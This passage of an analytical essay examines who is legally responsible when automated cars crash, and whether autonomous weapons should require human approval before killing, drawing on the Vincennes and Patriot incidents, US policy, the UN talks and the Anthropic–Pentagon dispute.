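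In both the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, a person looked away and the car detected obstacles but did not brake for them. The jury in the Key Largo civil case could assign each side a percentage of the fault, whereas prosecutors in Tempe charged one person and did not charge the company. But more than seven years after the Key Largo crash, the courts have still not settled what Tesla owes.

### Who is liable while the system drives

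Legislators can avoid some of these disputes by deciding beforehand who is responsible for the driving. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. Its main provisions are not yet in force, and the government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The Act calls the person who could take the controls the "user-in-charge". While the authorised system is driving, that person cannot be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge still has the driver's other duties, such as insuring the vehicle and staying sober.

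The immunity ends when the user takes control or when the time allowed for responding to the car's takeover request runs out, even if the user has done nothing. A user who has fallen asleep can therefore regain a driver's legal duties while still asleep. This rule is less harsh because the government may authorise such a system only if the vehicle can deal safely with a user who fails to respond. A user who chose to sleep can fairly be held responsible, although somebody who has had a stroke should not be.

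A user who does respond to a takeover request may be in a more difficult position than one who doesn't. They become fully responsible as soon as they take back the controls, often well before their steering has settled. Courts should therefore judge their driving by what a careful person could do immediately after taking over.

The Act also creates offences for companies that withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies. Another offence covers marketing that could make drivers think an unauthorised car can safely drive itself. That offence would be relevant to a commercial like the one the Benavides ruling describes, in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

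Under a 2018 British law, if an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims, who do not have to prove that anyone at the manufacturer was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Germany achieves much the same with older rules. The keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is liable for injuries caused by its operation, with narrow exceptions, even if nobody was at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Under a 2017 amendment, a person who activates an automated system remains the driver while it steers. They may turn away from the road but must be ready to take over when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that they should. The amendment also doubled the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries in these cases, to €10 million.

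A pedestrian injured in Germany does not need to find out whether the human or the machine made the decision. The vehicle keeper's insurer pays, and can then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer. This is much better for the pedestrian than a long trial over Autopilot's design, but it punishes nobody, so criminal law and regulation are still needed to deal with companies that take reckless risks.

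When the UN adopted its rules for automated driving systems, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, wrote in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that "responsibility should not be transferred to the user" while such a system is performing the driving task. The FIA speaks for motorists and has an interest in protecting them, but the principle is sound. It should not excuse a user who ignores a takeover request or tampers with the sensors, because those are the user's own acts.

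The FIA's principle would not have helped McGee, because legally Autopilot was only assisting him. The federation says that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving, and that regulators should not underestimate how demanding it is to supervise such a system. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, want companies to document why they consider their handover time long enough. That document would help a court decide whether a person had a real chance to act.

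### Which duties need a human who could have acted otherwise

The word "responsible" covers several duties, and only some of them depend on a person having had a real choice.

| Duty | Must somebody have been able to act otherwise? | Who can bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting moral blame or criminal punishment | Yes, with enough time, information and ability | A driver, operator, engineer or manager |
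| Paying punitive damages | Yes, because they punish misconduct | A company whose staff knew of the danger and could have reduced it |
| Responding to a takeover request | Yes | A fallback user who is awake and has enough time |
| Compensating victims | No | An insurer, keeper or manufacturer |
| Explaining what happened | No, but they need access to the data | The manufacturer or operating company |
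| Correcting the fault or withdrawing the vehicles | No, but they need the power to do it | The manufacturer, operating company or regulator |

Only the first three duties can support the argument that a human must have been able to decide, and even they do not require a human decision at the moment of the crash. The people at Uber who approved the braking delay had months to choose differently, far longer than Vasquez had. A prosecutor deciding whether anyone deserves punishment should therefore examine decisions like theirs as well as what the person in the driver's seat did.

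Somebody must be answerable for compensation, explanation and repair, and legislators can name that person or company before the vehicle goes on the road. Whoever they name must also have the means to meet these responsibilities, such as enough money to pay the victims. Lütge and colleagues suggest that each country consider designating an organisation allowed to examine a vehicle's code and data after a fatal crash, so that the explanation does not depend entirely on the vehicle's manufacturer.

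## Does a decision to kill need a human?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has activated it. Compensation and repair are responses to accidents, but the deaths this weapon causes when it works properly are intended. Deciding who must compensate the victims' families therefore does not settle whether a machine should choose whom to kill.

The person an autonomous weapon kills has not meaningfully accepted the risk. Even pedestrians benefit from road traffic, which brings deliveries and ambulances, but a weapon's targets don't benefit from its use. An enemy will also try to deceive the weapon, while other drivers rarely try to deceive an autonomous car.

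The question is harder when there is little time to decide. A car can stop when the right action is unclear, and a weapon used for attack can hold fire. A weapon used for defence may have no safe default, because holding fire can let through a missile that kills everyone aboard a ship, and the ship's crew may have only seconds to decide.

### The case for requiring a human decision

In 2012, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued on grounds of dignity that killing can be legitimate only if a person has weighed the reasons for it, and that people therefore have a duty not to delegate that decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the traditional guardian of the law of war, takes a similar view. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data,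 algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

A common reply is that older weapons do not respect dignity either. A gunner who shells a wood knows nothing about the individuals in it. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, accepted much of this in 2019. She concluded that such weapons can violate dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and that critics would be wiser not to rely on dignity alone. That seems right, because if machines killed 20 civilians where soldiers would have killed 30, it would be hard to justify ten more deaths for the sake of having a human decide.

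Under the laws of war, the rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and to spare fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that machines could not make these judgements, partly because they could not understand people's intentions.

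Machines have become much better at recognising objects since then, but judging proportionality also requires somebody to know what the attack is for. Destroying a bridge may have great military value until the enemy's tanks have crossed it and none afterwards, even though the bridge looks the same to a sensor throughout.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a commander can make that judgement before launch, as commanders already do with long-range missiles. But the judgement holds only while the commander's information remains correct. Defenders add that a special ban is unnecessary because existing law forbids the use of a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Relying on existing law, however, leaves each government to judge its own weapons, usually in secret.

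*Mind the Gap*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2015, added the argument that no one might be held accountable for a machine's unlawful attack. A commander might escape conviction unless they knew, or should have known, that the attack was likely, and immunity would usually protect armed forces and their suppliers from civil claims. The usual reply is that whoever launches a weapon is responsible for it, and responsibility gaps are often smaller than they first appear. But being able to hold a particular person accountable matters more in war than on the road, where an insurer can compensate victims without anyone proving fault. A family whose house an enemy machine has destroyed rarely has an insurer to claim from.

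### The case for letting the machine fire

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines may eventually obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do, though he does not claim they will be perfect, and that this would save civilians. A robot need not shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. It does not act out of fear or revenge. It could also record and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

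Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Advocates of human judgement do not deny that soldiers make terrible mistakes. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay that begins with the writer's Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan.

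Human Rights Watch replies that emotions also restrain people. A soldier may pity a frightened child or refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a machine that obeys reliably will also obey a commander who wants a massacre. Arkin proposes machines that would refuse unlawful orders, but the government that buys them would control the software and could remove that safeguard.

Arkin's argument is also hard to prove. Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles on the same streets, but an army has no similar record for a new weapon. Results from a test range may not hold against an enemy who is changing tactics to defeat the weapon. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until machines can meet his proposed standard. His argument is a good reason to continue research, but it does not yet justify trusting machines to decide which people to kill.

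The argument from missile defence is much stronger today. In 2015, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American defence analysts, counted at least 30 countries that had defensive weapons with an automatic mode under human supervision. If several missiles approach a ship together, a crew that must approve each shot may die before it can approve them all. The shots are also aimed at missiles rather than people, so the objections about dignity and surrender hardly apply.

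Most critics accept some autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the aim is not to ban them all. It recommends prohibiting those that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. Under such rules, a ship could still defend itself automatically against missiles. The serious disagreement is about attacks on people, and on vehicles and buildings that may have people inside.

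### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

Human involvement can mean three different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Consents to each attack | The weapon holds fire |
| Supervision with a veto | Watches and can stop an attack | The weapon fires |
| Limits set beforehand | Fixes the permitted targets, place and duration | The weapon fires at whatever fits the limits |

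If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, a weapon that needs human approval won't fire, but one that a human can only veto will. Requiring approval therefore protects the target, while a veto protects whoever the weapon is defending. This makes a veto reasonable against an incoming missile but a poor safeguard for a person on the ground, because the weapon could go ahead and kill them if the radio link broke.

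Whether the operator can use either power depends on the time available. Let *T* be the time between detection and the last moment at which a decision could change the outcome. The machine uses *m* of it before it alerts anyone. The operator then needs time to notice the alert (*n*), understand it (*u*), check it against another source (*c*) and act (*a*). An informed decision is possible only if

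*T* − *m* ≥ *n* + *u* + *c* + *a*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the machine uses 5 seconds and the operator then needs 35: 2 to notice, 10 to understand, 20 to check and 3 to act.

| Situation | *T* | Time left for the operator | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile is close to a ship | 20 s | 15 s | Understand the alert and act, but not check it |
| An unidentified aircraft is approaching | 220 s | 215 s | Check it several times |
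| A system proposes ten targets together | 300 s for all ten | about 29 s each | Approve each one without a full check |

The third case is easy to overlook because a person formally approves every attack. Adding targets leaves less time for each decision, just as a faster missile does. An army could double the number of strikes without adding staff and still claim that a human had made every decision.

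Official definitions may miss software's part in choosing targets. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the American debate has exposed a lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That is sensible, because if software finds, ranks and proposes the targets, a definition that considers only who presses the button will overstate the human's part.

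Limits on where and how long a weapon operates determine how many innocent objects it will encounter. Suppose one civilian vehicle that resembles the target enters each 100 square kilometres every hour, and the weapon wrongly attacks 5% of such vehicles. Over 10 square kilometres for one hour, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in every 200 missions. Over 100 square kilometres for a day, the same software would make an expected 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 wrong attacks per mission, which is 240 times as many.

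Short missions also keep the commander's judgement up to date. A commander may know that a road will be free of refugees for the next twenty minutes but can't know this for the next week. Control in advance is therefore convincing for weapons only if the limits are tight.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. By the official account, the ship's captain had the 220 seconds shown in the table between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

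The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. Somebody had linked the aircraft to a military code, and other crew members then reported that it was losing altitude. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

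Arkin uses the case as an example of people fitting evidence to what they already believe. It supports his view of human weakness and shows that a crew with enough time can still make the wrong final decision. But Aegis supplied accurate measurements that the crew had to interpret, and it had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. A machine programmed to fire at any approaching aircraft that did not answer radio warnings might have killed the same passengers, since the airliner did not answer the ship's calls.

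The main displays also did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work this out from successive altitude readings. Adding an arrow to show the direction could have helped more than giving another person a veto.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people trusted American Patriot air-defence systems that had misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

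The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the air traffic. By the formula above, the operators had time for a check but very little information to base it on.

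A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That might have suited the heavy missile attacks the army had designed the system for. But in Iraq, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

With those numbers, even software that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false warnings along with the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew trained to believe every warning would not know how often the warnings were false.

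The task force recommended more involvement and control by operators. That is right only if operators also get independent information, such as a link to the people directing the aircraft. Without that information, the Patriot crew would have seen the same wrong label on the screen even if they had been given more authority. The crew of the Vincennes, however, had good data and needed help interpreting it.

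### What American policy requires

A 2012 Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, sets out US policy. The department revised it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found that the revision clarified the directive more than it changed its substance.

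The 2023 directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. What is appropriate depends on the circumstances. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The main safeguard in American policy is a review by senior officials before a weapon's development begins and again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. In effect, the policy already treats missile defence differently from attacks on people, although it allows officials to approve weapons that select people as targets.

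This policy is now under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to CSIS, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Annual reviews make sense because the technology changes quickly, but if the Pentagon can rewrite a limit every year, how firm that limit is depends on what the current leadership wants.

Congress could make the limits more durable. A Senate committee approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. "Authority" would need a careful definition,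 because even an officer who approves a target every few seconds has authority.

The Pentagon is organising to use these weapons more widely. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had received deadlines for setting it up.

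### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons. In 1995 members agreed to a protocol that banned blinding lasers before they were in wide use, and the ICRC often cites it as a precedent.

Support for new rules looked strong before the convention's review conference in November 2026. In August, the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" (quoted in The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan for governments to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028.

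But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel are also resisting binding rules, according to the same report.

Supporters of a treaty then weakened the text to keep Russia and the United States on board. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, during the last night, they changed the "protocol" to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. By 3.30 on Saturday morning, they had also replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions".

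The UN arms conference gave a group of government experts a two-year mandate, announced on 21 November, to draft the instrument. The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be legally binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss hosts called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree to a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

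Russia maintains that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. That law does prohibit using them to attack civilians, but it does not specify how large an area a weapon may search, for how long, or whether it may select people as targets at all. Armies that accept the principle of distinction can answer these questions very differently, as the earlier calculation suggests.

Løvold thinks governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Campaigners did this successfully with landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence what other countries buy and what the public tolerates, without binding the armies most likely to use these weapons on a large scale.

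### What the American and Chinese leaders agreed

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

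Neither phrase is precise. A commander who releases a weapon for a week is "involved" in its decisions, and so is an operator who approves each shot. Without a text, nobody can tell which arrangement the leaders meant, whether missile defence is an exception or how either country would check the other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a more precise understanding, affirming that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the wording. The newer statement may cover far more weapons, but it is of little use until the two governments write it down.

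### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI suppliers can also try to set limits. In 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

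Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

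The dispute is about who may require human approval before a weapon kills, and neither decision establishes whether that approval is needed. The government reasonably argues that an elected administration, not a company, should decide how to defend the country. Anthropic's position is also reasonable, because a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and companies can normally refuse to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe.

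A contract is a weak way to impose a rule about killing, because it binds only one supplier and the Pentagon can buy from another that asks for no such terms. A contract that allows "any lawful use" is only as restrictive as the law, and no general American statute requires a person to approve each attack.
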